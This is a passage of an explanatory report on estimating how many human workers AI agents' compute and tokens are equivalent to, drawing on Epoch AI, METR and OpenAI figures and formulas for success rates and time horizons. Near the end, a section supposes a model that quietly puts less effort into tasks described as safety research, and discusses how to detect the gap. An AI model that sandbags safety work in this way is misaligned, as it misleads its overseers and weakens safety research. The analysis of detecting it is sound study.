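Inference compute for research fell by more than half on Astra but by only about 2 percent in total, so tracking Astra alone would have overstated the decline. OpenAI considers the data consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models, and reports from its staff support this explanation.

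Research may have slowed even though the total stayed nearly constant, because an experiment on an older model may reveal less about how to train the next one, and researchers who had to switch projects probably lost time. The decline in Astra's allocation is also a poor measure of lost research. Most of the Astra-class experiments between July 20 and August 6 tested new safety and security measures, so part of that week's decline was in security testing.

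The data also cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed. The missing 2.3 chips in every 100 may have gone to pre-training, serving customers or internal inference, or sat idle. Chips could also have moved into reinforcement learning from elsewhere, in which case some other part of the company's research shrank.

Internal inference could mislead in the same way. If a company barred its agents from using its strongest model, researchers might run more agents on an older one, or use the freed chips for experiments they had planned themselves. In the second case, internal inference would fall sharply while the company's research computing stayed the same. An outsider who had only the internal inference figure couldn't tell whether the company had cut its research.

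## From chips and tokens to a number of human workers

OpenAI may spend 2 to 6 percent of its computing on internal inference for research, but people usually want to know how many human researchers that is equivalent to. Converting chips to tokens is mostly a matter of engineering, but converting tokens to people requires a conversion rate, and the choice of rate can change the answer by a factor of several thousand.

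### From chips to tokens

The number of tokens that a group of identical chips can generate in a day is

$$T = 86{,}400 \times \frac{n\,s\,u}{f}$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips, $s$ is each chip's peak number of arithmetic operations per second, $u$ is the utilization (the fraction of that peak the chip reaches in practice), and $f$ is the number of operations the model needs for each token. The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

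The size of the model determines $f$. A model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, and generating a token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, so $f$ depends on the number of active parameters. A model with 150 billion active parameters needs about 300 billion operations per token.

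Utilization is low because a chip's arithmetic units often sit idle while it fetches the parameters and the stored record of each session from memory. Suppose 1,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 2 quadrillion operations a second, run at 10 percent of their peak. With a model that needs 300 billion operations per token, they generate about 670,000 tokens a second, or 58 billion a day.

Errors in the inputs multiply. If utilization is between 5 and 30 percent and the model needs between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, the same 1,000 chips could generate between 14 billion and 520 billion tokens a day.

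### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI used this kind of calculation to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. The inputs are more than a year old, but the method is still a good example of how such estimates are made.

Epoch AI started from press reports suggesting that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44 percent of them ran models, which gives the 480,000 chips in the learning-rate example. Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 5 to 30 percent, based partly on two models with public parameters, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. That gave about 10²⁵ operations a day, roughly 12 percent of what 480,000 H100s could do at full speed.

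Epoch AI based that example's 100 to 600 billion operations per token on a guess that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Dividing 10²⁵ operations a day by the operations per token gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI rounded to between 10 and 100 trillion.

A second calculation started from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier, and would have reached about 4 billion by September if that growth continued. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding an assumed 25% for businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two calculations, with their uncertainties, into a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

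The agreement between the two is only weak reassurance. A typical chat reply is a few hundred words long, so most of the 4,000 tokens would have to be hidden reasoning or input text, and nobody outside OpenAI knew the real average. Epoch AI also compared its median with Google's total, which was 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day. That total probably includes input tokens and tokens processed by much smaller models.

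The estimate went out of date quickly. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025. Because newer chips also do more computation per watt, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the 480,000 chips would have doubled by spring 2026.

Nearly all of the 19 trillion tokens also went to customers, so converting them into a number of workers gives the size of the workforce OpenAI could have run if it had shut down ChatGPT and used every inference chip for other work.

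### Three exchange rates

One way to convert tokens into workers is to estimate how many tokens a person thinks in a day. Epoch AI assumed a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute, which comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

This calculation treats one GPT-5 token as equal to one token of human thought. Epoch AI doubted this, pointing out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it.

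Another way is to count the tokens a model uses on tasks that people have been timed on. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens are the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. By the thinking-speed figure, a person thinks about 30,000 tokens in an hour, so GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person on the same task.

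Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed and METR calculations into a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval spans a factor of 750 because uncertainty about the chips, their utilization and the size of GPT-5 multiplies the uncertainty about the exchange rate. The median is close to 7.5 million, the middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale. The thinking-speed calculation seems to have raised the top of the interval much more than the median.

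Some earlier estimates divided a stock of computing power by the computing power of the human brain, without counting tokens. Epoch AI included a version of this for comparison. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in 24 hours, and OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would equal those of about 116,000 brains.

Epoch AI rounded this figure of 116,000 to 100,000 and described it as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate. But its estimate of seven million is 60 times 116,000, or 70 times the rounded number. A ratio of 500 would require an estimate of about 50 million workers.

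Even 60 is too high for a fair comparison, because the thinking-speed and METR rates assume an eight-hour workday while the brain calculation assumes 24 hours. A brain working eight hours needs only 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the same chips could run about 350,000 brains, one twentieth of 7 million.

### One organization, three workforces

Suppose a research organization has 200 staff, and its agents write 10 billion tokens a day with a model that needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

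| Exchange rate | One worker's day | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed, 8 hours | 240,000 tokens | About 42,000 |
| METR software tasks, 8 hours | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 1,250 to 12,500 |
| Computing power of the brain, 24 hours | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 144 to 864 million tokens | 12 to 70 |

The largest estimate is about 3,600 times the smallest, so the organization's agents could be anything from a small addition to its staff to a workforce 200 times as large.

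A worker count based on the thinking-speed rate depends on how many tokens the model generates as it works. If the organization switches to a setting in which the model reasons for twice as long before each step, its estimated AI workforce rises from 42,000 to 83,000, even if the extra reasoning has no effect on the results. The estimate also assumes that people at work think in words, at a constant speed, for eight hours without a break.

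The METR rate is the best of the three because it starts from tasks that somebody needed done and compares the tokens the model used with the time a person took. But the tasks are software problems with clear goals, and much research isn't like that. The rate is also specific to GPT-5. If a newer model needs half as many tokens for the same task, 10 billion tokens do the work of twice as many people, so using GPT-5's rate would undercount them. The calculation also assumes that the agents' work succeeds, which it often doesn't.

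Under the brain rate, making a model more efficient lowers the estimated number of workers. If the organization halves the operations its model needs, its agents still write the same 10 billion tokens, but the estimate falls from between 12 and 70 workers to between 6 and 35. The rate doesn't measure what the model accomplishes, and it assumes that a machine needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work.

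That assumption made more sense when no machine could do the work and researchers wanted a rough idea of how much computing one might need. The brain figure is also very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, but estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Over that range, the invented organization has between a tenth of a worker and 7,000 workers.

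### Copies and speed from memory bandwidth

A worker count also leaves out how fast each worker is, as Epoch AI acknowledged. The 80 million workers in the thinking-speed calculation could be 27 million copies of a model thinking at human speed around the clock, or 270,000 copies thinking 100 times as fast.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, estimated both the number of copies and their speed from memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. *Memory bandwidth* is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. To generate a token, a chip must read the model's parameters and the stored record of the session, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic when sessions are long. Epoch AI had accounted for memory bandwidth only indirectly, through low utilization, and described modeling a company's total memory bandwidth as the more sophisticated approach.

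To find total bandwidth, an analyst multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's bandwidth and adds the results. Epoch AI does this for all AI chips shipped worldwide. The main difficulty is that Nvidia reports its H100 and H200 chips together, although their memories differ, so Epoch AI estimates the mix from six public data points.

The next step is to work out how copies share the bandwidth. If $B$ copies run on one group of chips, each copy's next token takes

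$$t = \frac{M + B\,k}{\eta\,W} + \ell$$

seconds, where $M$ is the size of the parameters in bytes, $k$ is the size of one copy's stored record, $W$ is the group's total bandwidth, $\eta$ is the fraction of it that the group reaches in practice, and $\ell$ is a fixed delay. Each copy then runs at $1/t$ tokens a second, and the group produces $B/t$. The chips have to read each copy's record separately, so $B$ multiplies $k$ but not $M$.

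Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives realistic values for this formula. It modeled Kimi K2.6, a downloadable Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on an Nvidia rack of 72 GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second. From 111 test runs of a nearly identical model, Epoch AI estimated that racks reach about 30 percent of that bandwidth and that each token adds a delay of about five milliseconds. A session's record takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, so an agent with a 50,000-token record, as in the learning-rate test, needs 1.75 gigabytes.

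| Copies on one rack | Tokens per second, each copy | Speed compared with human thinking | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 112 | 13 times | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 6.6 times | 55,000 |
| 5,000 | 17 | 2 times | 85,000 |

Running fifty times as many copies produces less than eight times as much text. The table leaves out the time the rack spends processing new input. It also leaves out *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. This can triple the speed of generating text.

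In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of its best model in March 2027, and they do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Multiplying 50,000 by 30 gives 1.5 million coders at normal speed, but the two separate numbers are more useful than the product, because the 50,000 fast coders could finish a long chain of dependent steps in a day that would take the 1.5 million a month.

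The bandwidth formula also shows why no single number of operations per token works for agents. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, could produce if they ran only Kimi K2.6. For requests with 1,000 tokens of output, the total was 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000, a fortieth of the first figure. Real agents would lose less throughput on long inputs because they reuse cached input, which makes long sessions affordable. Epoch AI left this reuse out by modeling each request as a single exchange.

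### Measuring chips by the agents they can run

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it converts chips into inference capacity. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip connections as well as arithmetic speed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that inference performance can improve much more than arithmetic speed alone would suggest.

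Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that, by the index, an Nvidia GB300 chip has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agents' work, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second. Connections between chips also affect capacity. A GB300 in a rack that links 72 chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, which uses the same silicon but has fast connections to only seven others.

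With such an index, the formula from chips to tokens gets shorter:

$$T = 86{,}400 \times \sum_j n_j\, r_j$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of chips of type $j$, and $r_j$ is the number of tokens per second that one such chip produces on a fixed workload. The analyst no longer has to guess utilization and operations per token separately, because $r_j$ already reflects both.

The change could greatly affect an estimate like the one for OpenAI. A fleet of 480,000 H100-equivalents could be 480,000 actual H100s or 192,000 GB300s, since each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s by arithmetic speed. But on agents' work, 192,000 GB300s have the capacity of 4.8 million H100s. Two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore differ tenfold in how many agents they can run. OpenAI's fleet in October 2025 was a mixture of chips, so if many of them were new, an estimate based on H100-equivalents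 probably understated how many agents the fleet could run.

Using the index also changes the estimated growth rate of inference capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales data and found that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity, in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. If both rates held for two years, an analyst who tracked only operations would undercount the possible AI workforce by a factor of about three. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that inference capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, the same rate it then estimated for computing power, because it expected arithmetic to limit inference in the long run.

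Other researchers directly measure how many agents a chip can run. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, some with 200 steps, and keeps adding agents until they fall below a set speed or wait too long for their first token. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, another downloadable Chinese model, the speed targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. Each result is tied to a speed, so a company can't report a bigger workforce by running its agents very slowly.

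According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 could run 57.5 agents at once and an H200 could run 1.4, a 41-fold difference. Part of this difference may come from software settings, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration and warned that it might have more room for improvement.

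Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated a workforce from agents per chip, without counting tokens. They projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need from 2025 through 2027, worked out how many GB300-equivalents that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They estimated that agents based on the best models, running nonstop, would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

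An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the estimate implies 33 to 167 million agents. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. These totals are consistent with about 33 million chips, each running one to five of the best agents or 57.5 DeepSeek agents. They cover the whole world's chips, so they cannot be compared with the 7 million for OpenAI.

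Li and Bye note that they compare only working hours, and that agents can work much faster than people, with varying quality. Their method is in effect a fourth exchange rate, which counts an agent-hour as one human hour. If the invented organization's agents write 50 tokens a second whenever they run, 10 billion tokens take about 56,000 agent-hours, or 6,900 agent-workdays. That falls within the METR range only by chance. On chips that ran the model twice as fast, the same tokens would count as 3,500 workers.

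### Whether the conversion does more harm than good

There is a good case for not converting agents into workers at all, because the result depends so much on the choice of method that it contains very little information about the invented organization. Using published methods, someone who wanted to alarm the public could say it had 42,000 AI researchers, while its own lawyers could say it had 12.

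The word "worker" is also misleading, because people take 7 million workers to mean 7 million jobs, a reading Epoch AI warned against. Current models cannot do many of the tasks that make up a job, however much computing they have. A real group of 12,500 researchers would include people who choose the problems and notice when a result makes no sense, and 10 billion tokens of code and log-reading leave out that work. Adding agents also differs from hiring, since returns to parallel work diminish. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that even very large groups of agents would bring dramatic gains in capability.

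The main reply is that people make the conversion anyway. When *Fortune* turned OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays into three days of research output, it used an unstated rate of one to one. Stating the rate lets readers correct it. The mistaken factor of 500 in the October estimate was easy to find because Epoch AI had published the numbers that went into it.

Some conclusions also hold at every exchange rate. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at about 10,000, not all of them researchers. The low end of its range for OpenAI, 400,000 digital workers, is 40 times that number, and even the brain calculation gives more than ten times as many. So in October 2025, one company's inference chips could probably have supplied more labor than the staff of all the leading companies combined on tasks that models could do, but only if the company had stopped serving its customers.

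The invented organization is a harder case, because the brain rate puts its AI workforce below its 200 staff and the other two put it far above. The METR rate is the only one of the three based on finished work, so the organization should use it, with token counts for its current model on tasks like its own.

Token counts alone are enough to track growth. If the organization's agents write 20 billion tokens next month instead of 10 billion, the estimated number of workers doubles at any of the conversion rates. Converting tokens to workers is useful for questions about people, such as whether to hire an engineer or buy more computing. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when an engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does, and that comparison depends on the same METR token counts as the estimate of workers.

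Epoch AI expects its calculation to become more meaningful as models learn to do more kinds of work, at least as a lower bound on AI's economic effect, because models will also do things that no person can. Today the calculation is least reliable for the parts of research that agents can't do. The right number of workers for those parts is zero, but multiplying tokens by any exchange rate gives a positive number.

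## Correcting for failures, human help and task difficulty

Multiplying tokens by an exchange rate counts a failed task the same as a finished one. A better method starts from the work that people would otherwise have done. An analyst estimates how many hours each task would have taken a person, multiplies by the chance that the agent succeeds, and subtracts the time people spend on instructions, review and failures. For $n$ similar tasks, the net gain in human hours is

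$$G = n\left[\,p\,h - c - (1-p)\,f\,\right]$$

Here $h$ is the number of hours one task would take a person, $p$ is the agent's chance of success, $c$ is the time a person spends instructing the agent and reviewing its work, and $f$ is the extra time a person loses when the agent fails.

### A hundred delegated tasks

Suppose researchers hand agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours. Writing instructions and reviewing the results takes 15 minutes per task, and each failure takes another 20 minutes to diagnose. If agents succeed 46 percent of the time, they finish work that would take a person 138 hours. Instructions and review take 25 hours and the 54 failures take 18, which leaves a net gain of 95 hours, or about 12 workdays.

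If agents succeed only 23 percent of the time, they finish 69 hours of work and people spend about 51 hours on them, for a net gain of about 18 hours. Doubling that rate raises the net gain about fivefold, because the finished work doubles while the human time falls only slightly.

| Success rate | Hours of work finished | Human hours spent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 52.5 | 52.5 | 0 |
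| 23% | 69 | 51 | 18 |
| 46% | 138 | 43 | 95 |
| 79% | 237 | 32 | 205 |

Below a success rate of 17.5 percent, the researchers would save time by doing all the work themselves. In general, the break-even success rate is $(c+f)/(h+f)$, so delegating short tasks saves time only if agents are reliable.

If the agents ran for three hours on each task, they would log 300 agent-hours at every success rate in the table. One agent-hour would be worth 0.06 human hours at a 23 percent success rate and 0.32 at 46 percent.

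The result also depends heavily on how much time people spend on instructions and review. If these take an hour per task instead of 15 minutes, the gain at 46 percent falls from 95 hours to 20, and at 23 percent it becomes a loss of 57 hours. But quicker review can miss failures. If reviewers miss one failure in ten and each missed failure later takes ten hours to trace, the gain at 46 percent falls from 95 hours to about 41.

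Researchers can also have an agent retry a task it failed. A METR review of ways to measure agents' ability describes *cost-of-pass*, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. In the example, the human time per finished task, including time lost on failures, is about 56 minutes at a 46 percent success rate and two hours and 12 minutes at 23 percent. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a task that an agent has already failed once is probably harder than average, so later attempts succeed less often.

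The formula can also count work that nobody would have done without agents. A researcher who used to test three variants of an idea may ask agents to test 30. The extra 27 might have taken a person 81 hours, but no one would have spent that long on them. Those tests may still be useful, but they are worth less than 81 hours of the researcher's time.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI estimated success rates of 23 percent for March 2026 and 46 percent for October 2026 on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and that agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same period.

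At these rates, it can be better to delegate longer tasks even though agents fail at them more often. A hundred six-hour tasks with a 35 percent success rate give a net gain of about 163 hours if instructions, review and failures take as long as before. But longer tasks usually produce more to review, and if instructions and review take an hour per task, the gain falls to 88 hours.

Success also varied by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time at writing the software that runs trained models for users.

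The table's figure for monitoring is probably too high, because a person who watches a three-hour run does other things in the meantime and may look at it for only 20 minutes in all. If $h$ is three hours, as in the table, 100 monitoring tasks save 205 human hours. If $h$ is 20 minutes, they lose about 6 hours. In practice, instructions for monitoring probably take less than 15 minutes, so the true gain is likely to be positive but far below 205 hours.

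OpenAI's rates leave out tasks that agents finished with help. In its September post, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Help can be a good use of a researcher's time. If 20 more of the 100 three-hour tasks succeed after a person spends half an hour correcting the agent, the net gain rises from 95 hours to about 152. An unaided success rate therefore understates the work that agents and people finish together, though including aided successes would overstate what agents can do alone.

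### Who judges success

An AI model judges whether each task succeeded and estimates how long it would have taken a person. In its September post, OpenAI describes an "agentic classifier", an agent that sorts other agents' sessions, and groups tasks by difficulty using the estimated human time. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so the rates in the two posts may not be comparable.

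Human time is hard to estimate from finished work, as METR found with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. METR asked a model to read the code changes and related discussion and estimate how long each improvement had taken. For six improvements whose makers METR interviewed, the model's total was about 37 percent too low. The model estimated about seven hours for a small change that one contributor remembered spending 40 hours on, because most of that time had gone into reading and failed experiments.

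METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58 to correct them. If OpenAI's classifier underestimates by the same factor, the three-hour tasks would take people about 4.7 hours, and the net gain at 46 percent would be 175 hours instead of 95. If the classifier overestimates and the tasks take people two hours, the net gain would be 49 hours.

OpenAI's September analysis also excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose the classifier could not decide on 30 of 100 tasks and judged 32 of the other 70 successful. The published rate would be 46 percent, but the true rate would be 32 percent if all the uncertain tasks had failed and 62 percent if all had succeeded. The net gain could then be anywhere from 48 to 148 hours. OpenAI did not report how many sessions it excluded.

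The most important limit of success rates is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60 percent of tasks with clear instructions and 10 percent of vague ones. If 26 percent of the tasks are clear, the overall success rate is 23 percent. If researchers learn from experience and 72 percent of the tasks they delegate are clear, the rate rises to 46 percent, although the agents haven't improved. Researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder problems, so the success rate could stay flat even if the agents improve a great deal. OpenAI cautioned that its rates don't separate better agents from changes in what researchers assign to them.

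The Rundown AI reports a survey that does not use the classifier. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without them, so the agents add two thirds of a worker for each person who remains. Dividing that by October's 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher makes one agent-workday worth about 0.12 of a human workday.

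The survey also has weaknesses. It was hypothetical, so nobody actually had to lose a colleague, and people who have reorganized their work around agents would find it painful to lose them at short notice. The answers do at least reflect the effort of reviewing bad work, which respondents deal with every day.

### Time horizons

METR chooses the tasks itself, which removes the problem of researchers delegating only what agents do well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. From its timed tasks, METR fits a curve to each model's results, such as

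$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + (h/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(h)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person $h$ hours, $H$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $H$ is three hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds at 75 percent of one-hour tasks, half of three-hour tasks and a quarter of nine-hour tasks.

An agent with a three-hour horizon fails, by definition, half the time on tasks that take a person three hours, so the horizon does not mean that the agent can replace a person for three hours. It also does not measure how long the agent works, since the agent might finish such a task in ten minutes or run overnight.

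The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12.

OpenAI's success rates imply a much shorter horizon than the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. If the two groups of tasks are treated as three and six hours long, a curve through the success rates reaches 50 percent at about 0.9 hours for March and about 2.4 hours for October. This is a rough calculation from two points, but October's result is about a fifth of the Opus 4.6 figure.

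The tasks explain much of the difference. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or contractor with little background could do in two hours. An experienced researcher might need far less time. OpenAI's researchers also delegate messy tasks in a large, changing codebase, with instructions they may have written in a hurry. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when judges assessed their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

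Scoring rules can affect a measured time horizon as much as the tasks do. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes three ways METR scored attempts it had flagged for the model's behavior. Counting them as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Dropping them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

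The most useful part of METR's method for converting agents into workers is the whole curve, because an analyst can put $p(h)$ into the formula for net gain and get a value for each task length. The horizon is only one point on that curve. METR does not publish a horizon for 99 percent success, since measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, but reliability that high would change the calculation for human time. In the 100-task example, going from 95 to 100 percent success adds about 17 hours, the same as going from 40 to 45. But an agent that never failed would also need no review, which would save another 17 hours if review takes ten of the 15 minutes per task.

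### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon doesn't account for how much the agent spent on compute. An agent that solves a three-hour task using $10,000 of compute scores the same as one that uses $10. A time horizon is also based only on success or failure, although many research tasks, such as making a training method faster, have no clear finish.

In July 2026 METR proposed the *expenditure horizon* for problems of this kind. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve equal progress. If $s_A(x)$ is the agent's progress after spending $x$ dollars and $s_H(x)$ is a person's, it is

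$$X = \sup\{\,x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\,\}$$

which is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well. Spending covers both the agent's tokens and the computing for its experiments.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers had cut the training time on eight H100 chips from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Interviews with two contributors and the corrected model estimates suggested that each further 1 percent cut in training time took a person about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The figure leaves out the volunteers' computing costs, which were modest. The two contributors had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records.

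METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. The agents had 32 H100 chips and ran for up to five days. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs, so counting only tokens would have left out most of the spending.

| Model | Expenditure horizon | Speedup that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,300 | About 1.5% |
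| GPT-5.5 | $2,300 | About 1% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | $0 | None |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress until METR reran their final versions. Training time varies from run to run, so an agent that times many variants and keeps the fastest is partly selecting lucky runs.

The horizons depend on how much METR assumed people would cost to achieve a 1 percent speedup. At $1,000 of human labor, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is only $120, and at $10,000 it is $14,400. METR therefore trusts the ranking of the models more than the dollar amounts. The speedrun's maintainer would also have accepted only some of the agents' changes, which produced about 60 percent of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and half of the speedup from GPT-5.5. Many of the changes the agents tried were small adjustments to settings, which help less with other models.

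### Why one exchange rate can't cover a whole task

The check on METR's assumptions also shows how each agent's progress changes with spending. If a 1 percent gain takes $1,000 of human labor, GPT-5.5 and a person make equal progress at $160, so the agent has gained 0.16 percent by then. The other two assumptions each give another point on that curve. At 16 human hours per 1 percent, the same run converts into human labor at three very different rates.

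| Spent on the run | Speedup by GPT-5.5 | Speedup by a person for the same money | Human hours the agent's speedup would take | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160 | 0.16% | 0.06% | 2.6 | $63 |
| $2,300 | 0.92% | 0.92% | 14.7 | $156 |
| $9,400 | 0.94% | 3.76% | 15.0 | $625 |

The agent was much cheaper than a person at first but four times as expensive by the end. It gained almost nothing between $2,300 and $9,400, while spending the same $7,100 on a person would have gained another 2.8 percent. An analyst who scaled up the result from the first $160 would conclude that $9,400 bought the equivalent of 150 hours of human work, when it bought 15.

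An agent's output at budget $x$ is worth $s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))$, the amount a person would have to spend to reach the same score. Dividing that by $x$ gives the exchange rate. The rate is the same at every budget only if the agent's curve is the human curve stretched or compressed along the budget axis, as it would be if the agent did exactly what a person does at, say, a third of the cost. In its review, METR draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than people's, which it thinks is accurate for most tasks today.

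An older test shows the same pattern over time. *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared agents based on two 2024 models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 61 machine learning experts on seven research tasks. With two hours each, every agent outscored the people. Given eight hours, the people beat the best agent scores and were still improving quickly.

METR explains the flattening by comparing it to picking apples. An agent picks the low fruit faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the high fruit, so running it again, or running ten copies, sends more pickers to branches that are already bare. People pick more slowly but can reach higher. On this account, an agent's progress relative to a person's depends on how much work other agents, not people, have already done on the problem. The March record already included at least one improvement made by AI, so agents may have had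 less left to find than on a problem that only people had worked on.

GPT-5 could make no progress on the speedrun. The previous section's exchange rate, 0.8 to 8 million GPT-5 tokens for a human workday, came from software tasks that the model could do. On the speedrun, even a trillion tokens would not have produced any human workdays of labor. An average rate across many tasks hides such failures, which matter most when the tasks agents can't do hold up the rest of a project.

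The range of tasks agents can do has been growing quickly. In METR's July results, GPT-5.5 found improvements where GPT-5 had found none, and both models are now several releases old. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized agents' research judgment. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

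If an agent beats people at every budget, their curves of score against spending never cross, and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. METR's review suggests comparing the cost of reaching one fixed score instead. If a person needs $5,000 and an agent needs $500, the agent costs a tenth as much. But people may be unable to reach some scores, in which case no number of human hours is equivalent to the agent's work.

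### Equal hours, unequal effort

All of these conversions assume that an agent tries equally hard whatever the work is for, which may not be true. Suppose a company gives one model matched coding tasks, describing half as safety research and half as research on making models more capable. The model completes 10 percent of the graded items under the safety description and 16 percent under the capabilities description.

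If those rates held across the company's work, an agent-hour of safety research would produce about five eighths as much as one of capabilities research, so a team would need 1.6 times the hours to finish the same amount. Net gain can fall by a larger proportion. If the 46 percent success rate in the 100-task example falls to five eighths of its value, about 29 percent, the gain drops from 95 hours to 37.5, because people spend the same time on instructions and review and more time on failures.

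The cause could be a lack of skill or a lack of effort. The model might know less about safety research, or its training might have led it to silently hold back on work that looks harmful, such as teaching another model to evade monitors.

A company that splits its agent-hours between safety and capabilities probably wouldn't notice such a gap in its totals. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's tally, in workweeks, of contributions to safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September. OpenAI calls the tally a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, and it doesn't measure how well their agents did the work.

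An agent that openly refuses a task wastes a few minutes of the researcher's time and leaves a short session in the log. One that quietly does worse work can run for as long as an agent that is trying, so the difference wouldn't show up in running time. Comparing success on matched tasks with different purposes is a better way to detect it, but a company has to know which purposes to compare.

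## Publishing the counts

No law appears to require an AI developer to publish any of the four counts. As of December 2026, the public has only the figures that companies chose to release, and most of those figures come from OpenAI.

### Who publishes what

| Developer | Agent-hours | Concurrency | Tokens | Inference compute by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
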